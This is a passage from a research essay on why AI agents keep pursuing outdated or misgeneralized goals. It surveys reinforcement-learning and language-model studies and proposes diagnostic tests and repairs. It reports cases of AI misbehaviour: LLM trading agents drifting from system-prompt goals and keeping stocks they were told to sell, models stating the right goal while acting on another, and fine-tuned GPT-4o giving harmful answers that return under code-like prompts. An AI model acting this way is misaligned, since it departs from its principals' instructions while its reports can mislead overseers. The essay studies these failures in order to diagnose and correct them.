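The pattern also appeared in a model trained on English and French. Well before step 100 of further training on English alone, the model had stopped writing French. It recovered immediately if French returned to the training text by about step 100, but relearned much more slowly if French returned later. Earlier work reached a similar conclusion. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes fine-tuning as typically adding a thin "wrapper" over existing capabilities, which a few training steps can revive. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026),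 a memorised secret that researchers had edited out of a model returned after one to three steps of training on that secret.

These experiments concern knowledge and skills more than goals. A model that still understands French may not be inclined to write it, and an agent that has stopped pursuing shields must still recognise them. Luo and colleagues also studied only training on example text and left reinforcement learning for future work.

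### When an old pursuit comes back

Psychologists have long studied the return of behaviour that seemed to have gone. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classical theory of learning, treats extinction, in which responses stop bringing a reward, as the erasure of what the animal had learned. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes that assumption as widely rejected, because the response can return in several ways:

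- In spontaneous recovery, it returns after time has passed.
- In reinstatement, it returns after the animal encounters the original outcome again by itself.
- In renewal, it returns when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened, for example to go back to where it first learned the response.

Researchers often study renewal with an ABA design, which *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* describes for drug-seeking. The animal learns to obtain the drug in setting A, stops in setting B, then returns to A. On this account, extinction creates a new memory that depends on the setting and competes with the old one.

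The same design would work for an artificial agent. The experimenter could correct the agent in new surroundings, then return it to the old ones while keeping the new reward. Restoring the old reward too would spoil the test, because the pursuit would be worthwhile again. Spontaneous recovery has no obvious counterpart in a program whose weights and inputs stay the same, because time alone does not change it.

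*Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik, 2026) defines resurgence as the return of an extinguished response when a newer, rewarded alternative starts to bring less reward. Stored values can also produce this without a second, competing memory, as when the agent at the fork went back to the key after the other option lost value.

When an old behaviour returns, it can carry information about the original training. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, Diaz and colleagues trained rats to press the central lever in a row of seven. The rats also pressed the neighbouring levers, less often the further they were from the centre. The experimenters then rewarded the rats for pulling a chain instead. When that reward also stopped, lever-pressing briefly increased, and the presses were spread across the levers in a similar way to those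 in training.

An experimenter might use relapse in an agent in the same way, to find out how broad a preference was before retraining hid it. If the old pursuit came back only in situations where it had once been rewarded, that would be evidence for a stale value. If it also came back in situations where it had never been rewarded, the original goal was probably too broad. No one seems to have tried this.

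Language models provide some evidence of renewal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) started with versions of GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000, harmful answers to the standard questions were close to zero. Harmful answers were about ten times as frequent, at 0.41%, when an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the original code training. The original GPT-4o gave none.

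The later training had therefore removed most of the behaviour, even in the old context, but the standard questions made the correction look more complete than it was. The corrective examples were ordinary conversations, so what the models learned from them may not have generalised to prompts that looked like code.

The model from Brown and Young does not allow for this. It closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model, and once an unrewarded object has lost its value, a change of setting cannot restore it. The model predicts that a blue diamond's value ends up at about 0.03, which may be too low if the agent learns to ignore blue diamonds only where it met them without reward.

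### When a network learns less well

An agent may also keep pursuing an old end because its network has become worse at learning anything, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) distinguishes this from catastrophic forgetting, since a network can keep its old abilities while becoming less able to acquire new ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained standard deep networks on one task after another, in both image recognition and reinforcement learning, and found that the networks gradually deteriorated until they learned no better than a shallow network.

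Such a network could produce stale values because it can no longer learn well from accurate rewards after the world changes. One possible reason is that as its parameters grow, each update changes the network proportionally less, which has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising this effective learning rate can restore much of the ability to learn new features.

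Loss of plasticity also complicates the fresh-agent control. If the older agent adapts more slowly than a new one, it may have a strong attachment to the old end or a general difficulty with learning. Teaching both agents an unrelated goal could help separate these explanations, because an older agent with a general difficulty should learn that goal more slowly too.

The red-diamond agents illustrate the problem, because they came to value crosses much less than new agents did. Brown and Young note that this is consistent with known plasticity effects, but their model reproduces the result without any decline in the ability to learn, because red already provided half of the value that the red cross needed. In the simplified model, an agent that starts with blue diamonds learns about red crosses as fully as a new agent does, whereas a general loss of plasticity would slow its learning too.

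The condition has no direct test. *AltNet* (2025) notes that the condition's precise cause is still unknown, so researchers use performance as a proxy. In reinforcement learning, performance also depends on which situations the agent seeks out, and an agent that keeps pursuing an old end may not collect the experience it needs to improve.

Evidence from one kind of training also may not apply to another. Most experiments switch abruptly between tasks, but *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that plasticity loss is less serious when the change is gradual. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that earlier studies left open whether the loss occurs in GPT-style models that learn many tasks from realistic text. Some of those studies covered only eight tasks, which may have been too few for the loss to appear.

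## How do the two explanations apply to language-model agents?

In a language-model agent, a language model reads text, chooses the next step and uses tools such as a web browser. Developers usually freeze the model's weights before release, but a user can still give the agent a new goal immediately by writing it down. An aim can therefore become outdated in places that a maze agent does not have, such as the user's written instructions.

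### Context, memory and weights

The context is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator who set up the agent), the user's messages, the agent's earlier replies and the results from its tools. Users normally update the context by adding a message, which leaves the old request above the new one. The operator can also edit or delete the old text.

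A saved memory, such as an unfinished plan or a note about the user's preferences, is kept outside the context and lasts from one session to the next. The agent's software copies memories into the context when they seem relevant. To update a memory, the agent has to rewrite it, delete it or mark it as outdated. Adding a second note that contradicts the first may not be enough, because the software might later retrieve only the first.

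The weights hold what the model learned in training, and only further training changes them.

An agent's context, memory or weights can be outdated while the other two are current. Suppose a user who always wanted the cheapest flight now wants the fastest. When she tells the assistant, her new request is in the context, but a saved note may still list her preference as cheap flights. If the assistant corrects the note but keeps following a search plan it wrote before her request, the memory is current but part of the context is outdated. The weights could be the only outdated part if the model learned to favour an airline that was once the fastest but has since changed its routes.

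Announcing a change makes it harder to distinguish a changed payoff from a new situation, because the announcement is a new observation. A model that ignores the announcement is acting on an outdated request, but it may also have learned the wrong way to weigh new instructions against old text, like the agent that kept following the wrong partner.

### A goal that was meant to be temporary

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents could stop pursuing an intermediate goal once it had served its purpose. Each agent managed a portfolio in a simulated stock market. Its system prompt told it to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but to pursue profit first as a step towards that goal. Once the fund reached a certain size, such as $5 billion, the agent had to notice this and return to reducing emissions.

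The profit phase lasted up to 64 trading quarters, and the researchers then followed the agent for ten more. They ran each test with 20 random seeds and measured goal drift, the tendency to depart from the original goal. For drift through action, they compared the agent's purchases with those in a baseline run that had no profit phase. An agent that put 60% of its available money into low-emission stocks, compared with 80% in the baseline, scored 0.2. For drift through inaction, they measured how many of the old profit-making stocks the agent still held at the end despite an instruction in the prompt to sell them, again compared with the baseline.

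All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, and only a little through inaction in the hardest conditions. Without outside pressure to keep pursuing profit, Claude 3.5 Haiku spent almost all its new money as intended, but it kept more of its old stocks after longer profit phases.

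The length of the text alone did not explain much of the drift. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated one token (a word or part of a word), most drift scores were much lower. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies and tool use with random strings. The agents drifted more when there were more of these strings, apparently because they imitated the meaningless replies instead of trading properly.

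Arike and colleagues conclude that agents tend to copy patterns from their own past behaviour, but they call their evidence only suggestive because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, the agents' persistence resembles the habits in Miller and colleagues' model, which grow stronger with repetition regardless of reward. But the agents' repetition builds up in the context, without changing the weights.

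### Editing the instruction but keeping the history

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation to test newer models. It found almost no drift over 30 quarters when emails and news stories pressed the agents to abandon profit for environmental goals. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, was the only exception.

The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini partway through a task. In one version, GPT-4o mini first spent 32 quarters minimising emissions as a temporary goal, then ten more in which it should have gone back to pursuing profit. A newer model then received the whole history and continued for another ten quarters. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but failed to sell the environmental ones.

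An unclear instruction can also lead an agent to keep old stocks. In a related takeover test, GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only when the system prompt explicitly required it to use its whole budget, including stocks it already held. The prompt in the 32-quarter test included this requirement, so ambiguity is a less likely explanation there.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then edited the original system prompt to ask for minimal emissions. They left the rest of the history unchanged and let the same model continue for 10 more quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched if it reasoned at length before acting, but its standard version consistently failed to switch, as did Qwen3-235B.

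These two models kept pursuing an outdated goal even though the instruction was current. The history may have caused this, but stakeholders were also sending the agents messages during the final phase, urging them to pursue profit. The researchers could not tell whether the models had overlooked the edit or had chosen to follow the earlier text. The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients, most of the newer models recovered much better after taking over from GPT-4o mini.

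### When users revise a request

Ordinary users change their requests too. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned standard test problems into conversations in which a simulated user added details, revised earlier ones and switched tasks. Each conversation ended with the original problem, so they could mark the final answer in the usual way. GPT 5.5's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5% after two changes of each kind. It fell only to 97.0% after two revisions alone, and to 87.5% after two task switches alone.

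An outdated aim does not explain every failure. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero on software problems, and Tack and colleagues report that it easily used up its allowed tool calls.

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in conversations where the user introduced constraints and later withdrew them. They kept a constraint only if obeying it after it was withdrawn would change the model's score. All eight models did worse than when they received the final request in a single message. GPT-5.4, for example, fully solved 60.8% of 125 tasks from a single message, but only 22.4% after the conversations with the most changes.

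Conversation length alone had little effect on scores. The average score was 0.734 when the first message contained the final request and nothing changed later, compared with 0.778 for a single message. In conversations of the same length with revisions, the score was 0.469.

The researchers also told Qwen3.5-122B what the final request was, while leaving the old conversation in its context. Its average score rose from 0.367 to 0.549, which closed about 44% of the gap to the single-message score of 0.778. Something in the retained conversation was evidently still lowering the score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plans and conclusions based on a withdrawn request can remain in the text and look valid. But the models often left a withdrawn requirement out of the final answer, and the transcripts also contained other errors, such as putting a new value in the wrong field of a tool request.

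*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows how the effect of an earlier step can persist outside the text. A user asked a web agent to compare walking and driving times to a university, then gave a different starting point while it was working. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the map's "From" field, so the agent compared times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the route before answering. The unsold stocks in the trading simulation are similar because the agent's past actions had left something in its environment that it still needed to undo.

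### Outdated memories

Sometimes the agent has to infer a change that nobody has announced. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, give the example of a user who cycles to work every day and later mentions having broken a leg. That remark doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning the user's commute should take it into account.

The researchers wrote 400 such scenarios and tested each with three kinds of prompt: a direct question about whether the old fact still held, a request that assumed it did, and an ordinary request, such as planning a commute, whose answer depended on the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score of the existing systems, at 55.2%. When the new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lived, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly, but it rejected the outdated assumption in only 30% of the requests that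 contained one. It took the change into account in 71% of the ordinary requests. It did worse on all three when the change affected the old fact indirectly, as in the cycling example.

Gemini received the conversations in its context, so a separate memory could not have caused its errors. Chao and colleagues also tested systems that store memories, and examined one, LightMem, in detail. When new information arrived, LightMem found the corresponding old entry among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. Most old entries therefore stayed in memory alongside the new ones. Even when LightMem retrieved the new information, it failed on 56.1% of the direct questions.

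*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) compared the two kinds of storage more directly. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 92% of questions about facts that had changed when it had the full conversation in its context, but 77% when it had to rely on a limited memory that it maintained itself. The drop suggests a problem with maintaining the memory, although the errors could come from losing current facts as well as from keeping outdated ones.

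Frequent rewriting can also damage memories that were correct. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents did better when they could choose to keep records of individual episodes than when they had to repeatedly condense them into general lessons. A wrong entry in an agent's memory may therefore be a summary that was never right. An engineer would have to compare it with the original record before calling it outdated.

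Most of these memory tests concern facts about users. They show how an outdated fact can misdirect an agent, but they are only indirect evidence that a saved goal would persist in the same way.

### "What's 6?"

A goal in the context can also be wrong without being outdated. In 2022, Shah and colleagues tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on simple arithmetic expressions. They gave it ten example dialogues, each with exactly two unknown variables, in which the computer asked for the variables' values and then calculated the answer.

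Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, so it had not simply learned to ask two questions. But when an expression had no unknowns, it often asked a needless question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied "6".

All ten examples had at least one missing value, so asking a question was always useful. The examples therefore fitted both the goal of asking for missing values and the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, but this did not prevent the mistake.

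Nothing had changed since Gopher received the examples, and asking for the value of a known number had never been useful, so this is goal misgeneralization. It came from the context, since the researchers had not trained Gopher on the task. Asking "What's 6?" would instead reflect an outdated value if a user had at first wanted the assistant to confirm every number, known or unknown, and later told it to stop. The assistant would then be following a request that no longer applied.

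### Adapting the tests

With a language-model agent, an experimenter can remove one possible source of an aim at a time. The table gives the conclusions expected from how the agent works, not the results of a single experiment. Each test needs several runs because a model's output can vary.

| Test | If the pursuit stops | If the pursuit continues |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the old instruction but keep the history | The rest of the history is not enough to sustain the pursuit | The old instruction is not necessary for it |
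| Clear the saved memory and keep everything else | The context and weights are not enough | The saved memory is not necessary |
| State the change explicitly | The agent can act on the change when told | Lack of information is not the whole explanation |
| Start a fresh session with no memory and only the current request | The weights and current request are not enough | The old context and memory are not necessary |

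The fresh session is a good starting point. If the agent doesn't pursue the old goal there, the experimenter can restore the memory and the old conversation separately to see which brings the behavior back. She should also reset the environment, because an old entry in a web form could make it look as though the model had kept the goal.

These tests show where a pursuit comes from, but not whether it was ever right. Gopher should stop asking needless questions in a fresh session without the ten examples, just as an agent should stop following an outdated request in a fresh session without that request. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can again try an unfamiliar case under the old payoff, which here means the conversation as it was before the change.

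In the flight example, suppose one airline has always been the cheapest. Before the user changes her mind, the experimenter could offer a cheaper flight with another airline. If the assistant still chose the usual airline, its goal was already wrong. If it chose the cheaper flight but kept choosing cheap flights after she asked for fast ones, the old request would be the more likely cause.

Evidence about outdated goals in a language model's weights is much thinner. Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in prompts and left goals acquired in training to future work. The other experiments, on changed requests and memories, also altered text, not weights. Small maze agents can keep preferences through a later stage of training, but this does not show that a released language model has kept a goal that was correct earlier in its training. If an agent keeps pursuing an end in a fresh session,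 the cause could be a goal that was once correct, a goal that was wrong from the start, or a misreading of the current request.

### Asking the model

The simplest test would be to ask the agent what it is trying to do. Arike and colleagues did this at the end of their runs, and another language model classified the answers. The agents that drifted most were the most likely to state a goal different from the original. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which hardly drifted, never did.

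An agent can state the right goal without following it, as most of the newer models did after taking over from GPT-4o mini in the 32-quarter test. A model can repeat the current goal from its system prompt even when something else is guiding its actions.

It is harder still for the model to explain why the behaviour persists, because it would have to identify whether the behaviour came from old text, a saved note or training. A plausible answer could be a guess based on the conversation, which the experimenter can also read. Arike and colleagues chose the trading simulation partly because it let them measure drift by what the agents bought and sold, rather than by the agents' own accounts.

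## How does the diagnosis change the remedy?

When a language-model agent follows an outdated request, the user or operator can often correct the text or start a fresh session. An aim in an agent's weights is harder to change, and the right repair depends on the cause. If the agent's value is outdated, it needs new information about what is rewarded now. Correcting a misgeneralized goal requires situations where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior, but the original reward rule can still be used because it was never wrong.

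### Learning again under the new payoff

The simplest repair for a stale value is to switch learning back on. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) gives some idea of how long this takes. A driving agent needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to an isolated change in how a small-scale car handled, and about 40,000 to adapt from a simulated car to the real one. The paper leaves changes in reward to future work. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) notes that standard Q-learning, a model-free method, struggles when the reward changes, and proposes that agents detect and respond to such changes.

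Old experience can keep an agent's estimate of a reward out of date. In the experiments with DreamerV2, a full replay buffer preserved the old estimate after the reward changed, while emptying the buffer made the agent forget the rest of its environment. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* describes a way to replace the outdated examples near the changed reward and keep the distant ones. Early in training, a network learns which situations lie only a few actions apart. Once the buffer holds enough examples from one neighbourhood, each new example from there replaces the oldest one nearby.

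With this buffer, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a third planning agent all came close to the best possible return after the change. DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at the changed target, compared with about 2.5 when it used a large conventional buffer. In the Mountain Car task, the new buffer held about 30,000 examples at the end, while the best conventional one held 4.5 million. The experiments covered only changes in reward, in environments that were easy to explore. If the layout changes too, the learned distances between situations can also become outdated.

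Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, had an agent discard old experience only after a sudden change. The agent, a version of DreamerV3, controls a simulated walking figure. It compares its current errors in predicting movement with its recent ones, so an abrupt rise counts as a change but slow drift doesn't. When it detects a change, it cuts its buffer from about 150,000 examples to the latest 10,000 and keeps everything else it has learned. Yang compared this with carrying on as before and with replacing the agent's model of movement. The table gives the average returns.

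| Change | Response | First 30,000 frames | Next 60,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | Carry on as before | 268 | 256 |
| | Replace the model of movement | 171 | 441 |
| | Discard old experience | 323 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | Carry on as before | 172 | 173 |
| | Replace the model of movement | 183 | 440 |
| | Discard old experience | 278 | 467 |

Discarding old experience led to faster recovery than replacing the model, but Yang treats their later results as a tie. In these comparisons, Yang triggered each response at the known moment of the change. When the agent had to detect doubled gravity itself, it did so within 200 to 1,000 frames and recovered to the same level.

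Discarding old experience hurt performance when the change was mild and most of that experience was still valid. With gravity at 1.5 times its usual strength, the agent that kept all its experience recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that discarded it levelled off at about 716. The evidence comes from one task, and the three repeats of each experiment all started from the same trained agent. The detector also monitors only predictions of movement, so a change in reward alone, such as monsters becoming harmless, would probably not trigger it.

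Engineers could instead train a replacement from scratch. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) compares revising a model with rebuilding it, for an agent that has to discover the rules of a changing system. On average, the revised model scored 3.48 to 9.69 points higher on a measure of overlap, and most of the gain came at a stage when the system had acquired a new rule. But when a rule had disappeared, the revised model did worse because it kept predicting that rule's effects, a mistake a rebuilt model can't make.

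### Going back to an abandoned option

An agent learns only from what it experiences, so one that has given up on an option may need a reason to try it again. An exploration bonus is one solution. *Planning, Learning and Acting* (Mahmood, 2020) describes the version in the Dyna-Q+ algorithm, which adds a bonus to an action's reward during planning. The bonus grows with the time since the agent last tried the action.

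Suppose someone refills the chest after the agent at the fork has abandoned the key. The agent values the key at 4.94 and the rival option at 5, so a bonus of 0.06 would send it back. One trip would not be enough to restore the key's value, because the chest's stored value has dropped to 2.06. On that trip, the key's value falls further, to 4.63, before the agent opens the chest and finds it full. If the bonus keeps sending the agent back, the key's value begins to rise on the fifth trip and passes 5 on the twelfth. To keep the agent returning, the bonus has to cover a gap of 0.75 when the key's value is at its lowest.

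*Worksheet 9* (2019), from a university course, reproduces two tests of Dyna-Q+ from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. In the first, a barrier moves after 1,000 steps and blocks the agent's route through a maze. Dyna-Q+, which has the bonus, earned more than an agent without it, both before and after the change. In the second, a shortcut opens after 3,000 steps. The old route still works, so no failure prompts the agent to look for a better one.

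In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski calculate the exploration bonus from a statistical model of how uncertain the agent should be, and apply it to mazes with moveable barriers. They note that finding the ideal balance between exploring and using what the agent already knows is generally intractable. If the bonus is too large, the agent loses reward by making needless checks.

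### Carrying the news back to earlier choices

An agent can also learn that an outcome has changed without updating the values of the choices that lead to it. Replay can update those values without more real trips. In the Dyna family of algorithms, a model of the world generates simulated steps between real ones, and a model-free learner uses them to update its cached values. The agent that had learned separately that the chest was empty still valued the key at 9. After six simulated pickups, the key's value would fall to 4.78, and the agent would take the rival option on its next real visit.

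*Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, by Gershman, Markman and Otto, reports the experiments on replay in people that Kool and colleagues review. At the starting point, action A paid 2 cents and action B paid 1 cent, and each action led to a different place. Without returning to the starting point, participants then learned that A's place paid 1 or 2 cents and B's place paid 10 or 25. Finally, they went back to the starting point and chose between A and B without seeing their rewards.

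In the first experiment, the share of choices for B rose from 12% to 56%, but only from 11% to 41% among participants who had to count tones while learning about the later rewards. Extra time reduced this disadvantage. In another experiment, all participants counted tones, and those who then listened to piano music for three minutes chose B 54% of the time, compared with 40% for those who went straight on. Counting tones during the final choices made no detectable difference. This suggests that participants had done much of the updating before they returned to the starting point, as replay predicts.

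The experiment also shows a risk in replay, which can apparently transfer new information to a choice where it doesn't apply. The final choices gave only the immediate reward, so A was still the better action, and a planner that looked ahead only as far as the available rewards would have kept choosing it. Gershman and colleagues add that other versions of the competing theories might also explain their results.

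A planner can also train the cached values during real experience. Its estimate goes into the target of the temporal-difference update:

δ = r + γ[kV_plan(s′) + (1 − k)V(s′)] − V(s)

Here δ is the prediction error, V_plan is the value the planner computes, V is the cached value, and k is the weight given to the planner's value. Suppose k is 0.5 and the planner assigns the empty chest a value of 0, but the agent still chooses by its cached values. On the first trip, the key's target is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10), or 4.5. With the same learning rate of 0.1, the key's value drops from 9 to 8.55, whereas the ordinary update left it at 9 on that trip. The agent switches after 10 trips instead of 15.

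The planner's estimate should be used only in the target. If the agent also averaged it into the prediction, it would predict 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 for the key. That equals the target, so the error would be zero and the cached value would stay at 9. These figures are calculated from the rule. The method helps only if the planner's own model is up to date.

### Situations that separate the proxy from the purpose

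An agent with a misgeneralized goal lacks experience of situations where pursuing the proxy earns less than pursuing the purpose, and none of these repairs supplies it. When designers know the proxy, they can often add such situations by hand, as when the coin was placed randomly in 2% of CoinRun levels. Longer episodes also provided them in Monster Gridworld, because they included boards without monsters. Designers who don't know the proxy need a way to find it.

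Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to solve the problem by having the agent form several hypotheses about its reward. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then let it explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward information. An algorithm called ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures, and the agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward. Alternatively, a "prudent" agent could pursue the average of both candidates without asking anyone.

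| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% |
| Agent with one human answer | 71.70% |

Even the best agent missed the coin on more than a quarter of the levels. ACE is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check, and the experiment covered only one game. A single answer was enough because there were only two candidates and one of them was right. The method also relies on images from the new situations, so it can't help with situations nobody has thought to explore.

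Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model to find the exceptions. They trained an agent in the cheese maze for 50 million steps, then gave GPT-4 Turbo descriptions of its runs. In 80% of queries, the model identified that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable in training. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in varied places, and GPT-4 chose the preferred run from each pair. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it for the agent's last 25 million steps, in the original mazes.

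Nait El Barj and Sautory repeated this with ten sizes of the region in which the cheese could appear during training. For seven of the sizes, the agent found cheese outside that region more often than an ordinary agent did, and for the other three it did so about as often. It did not improve when the cheese was always in the same corner during training. GPT-4 was better at supervising the task than performing it. It was given 100 runs, half of which had reached the cheese, and correctly judged whether the cheese had been reached in 77 of them, but it solved only 5 of 50 mazes itself.

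### Training on the worst cases

By 2025, researchers had moved towards searching for the exceptions automatically. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a method based on regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets. A mouse that always goes to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there. If the cheese is elsewhere, and the best policy would earn 0.9 while the mouse earns nothing, its regret is 0.9, however rare such mazes are.

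Minimax-regret training aims to make an agent's highest regret as low as possible. A program called the adversary searches for training levels on which the agent has the most regret, the agent trains on them, and the adversary searches again. If the adversary searched only for low returns, it might choose mazes that no agent could solve.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training an agent to minimize its maximum regret would prevent goal misgeneralization if the training worked as intended. An agent that can observe the whole level could in principle perform optimally on every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that minimum, the agent's regret is at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. This bound holds even if exceptions were rare in training and make up all of deployment.

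Practical methods fall short of this ideal. One stores high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly, and another, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the stored levels. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods prevented the failure when 1% of the original levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. A version of ACCEL that calculated regret exactly was robust in all three games even at 0.001%, the lowest nonzero proportion tested.

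Designers usually can't calculate regret exactly, because they don't know the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested an estimate that uses the highest return the agent has achieved on a level. In Keys and Chests, agents seldom get a high return by chance on the levels with few chests, so this estimate is unreliable, and ACCEL did worse with it than ordinary training did. The adversary also can't repeat an exception that never appears, so when the original levels contained none, ACCEL could prevent the failure only if its edits could create some. The reward must also be correct on those rare levels, which is harder to ensure outside a simple game.

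If predictions like those tested in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* become reliable beyond small mazes, designers could also compare training plans in advance and reject those likely to produce the wrong goal.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Suppose an engineer decides that the 25-step agent's preference for shields is outdated and trains it for longer on 25-step episodes. The agent already has accurate information about those episodes, and boards without monsters remain rare, so its surplus of shields should largely remain. The language-model experiment supports this, since even a reward model designed to penalise the proxy made no difference when the cheese was always in the corner during further training. The 25-step agent's training reward would look excellent throughout, which might persuade the engineer that the repair had worked.

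Discarding old experience as stale data could make matters worse. If the agent's buffer contains a few boards without monsters, clearing them out removes the only evidence against its habit of collecting shields everywhere.

Improving the agent's understanding of the world can also backfire. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts what will happen after each action and one that predicts how much reward each situation brings. Improving the first model should reduce capability failures, but if the second is systematically biased, the agent will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal. A mouse that aims for the corner instead of the cheese might miss the corner and find the cheese by accident if its map is poor, but with a perfect map it would go straight to the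 corner every time.

The argument is a thought experiment, and it assumes that the error is in the agent's estimate of reward. It also applies to some outdated values. With an accurate map and an outdated value for the chest, the agent could find a detour to the empty chest, while a worse map might have led it to give up. But if the agent's model of the world is outdated, the right repair is to correct that model.

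The opposite mistake is to treat a stale value as a misgeneralized goal. Suppose the engineer responds to the harmless monsters by training the 200-step agent on a wider range of boards in the original simulator, where collisions still cost a point. The agent learns even more strongly that shields are valuable when monsters are near. Minimax-regret training would have the same fault, because the adversary would calculate regret from the old rule and choose boards where the agent collected too few shields.

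Broader training before deployment can't cover every later change in payoff. If there are ten kinds of object and each may or may not earn a reward, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible reward rules. Even an agent that has learned to check which rule applies can do so only by observing its rewards or asking someone.

### Choosing a repair with two or three tests

An investigator who can do only a few tests should start by comparing the payoff records, because that doesn't require running the agent. The records might show a change like the one in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026), where touching a certain object used to earn a robot a reward but now brings a punishment.

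The next test puts a copy of the agent from before the suspected change in unfamiliar situations under the old payoff. Together, the two results suggest where to begin. The table follows from the definitions, not from a trial of the procedure.

| Has the payoff changed? | Did the earlier copy pursue the useless end in unfamiliar situations? | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Stale value | Retrain under the current payoff, discard experience that the change has made wrong, and send the agent back to options it has abandoned |
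| No | Yes | Misgeneralized goal, unless the agent lacks the skill to do better | Train on situations in which the proxy and the purpose come apart |
| Yes | Yes | Possibly both | Train on a wide range of situations under the current payoff |
| No | No | Neither explanation has support yet | Check whether the reward favours the means itself or the persistence pays on average, then try more situations |

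The best third test depends on these results. If the cause appears to be a stale value, the investigator can retrain the agent in one place and check whether the correction carries over to places the agent hasn't revisited. If the goal appears to have misgeneralized, she can briefly train a copy on some of the exceptions and test it on others, to check that it hasn't just learned another proxy. Quick success on the new exceptions suggests that the agent already had the skill but had the wrong goal.

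When there are no payoff records or earlier copies, the investigator can run a fresh-agent control by training several new agents under the current conditions alone. If they learn to pursue the same useless end, giving the old agent more of the same training is unlikely to help. If they don't, replacing the old agent with one of them may be the best repair, as long as the new agent also behaves well in unfamiliar situations.

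If the cause remains unclear and replacing the agent is too expensive, the safest repair is to retrain it on a wide range of situations under the current payoff. Training should include the old object but give no reward for it, since leaving it out can preserve the old preference. This gives the agent both current rewards and examples where the proxy fails. Retraining this way costs more than a targeted repair and still depends on a correct reward, so the investigator should hold out some situations to test the result.

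In the meantime, the operator can restrict the agent to tasks where someone checks its choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to earlier work on agents that recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, though asking carries a penalty. This could catch many errors from a misgeneralized goal, but it could miss a changed payoff, which can arise in a situation that looks familiar. To catch that, the operator would have to keep comparing the rewards the agent receives with those it predicts.
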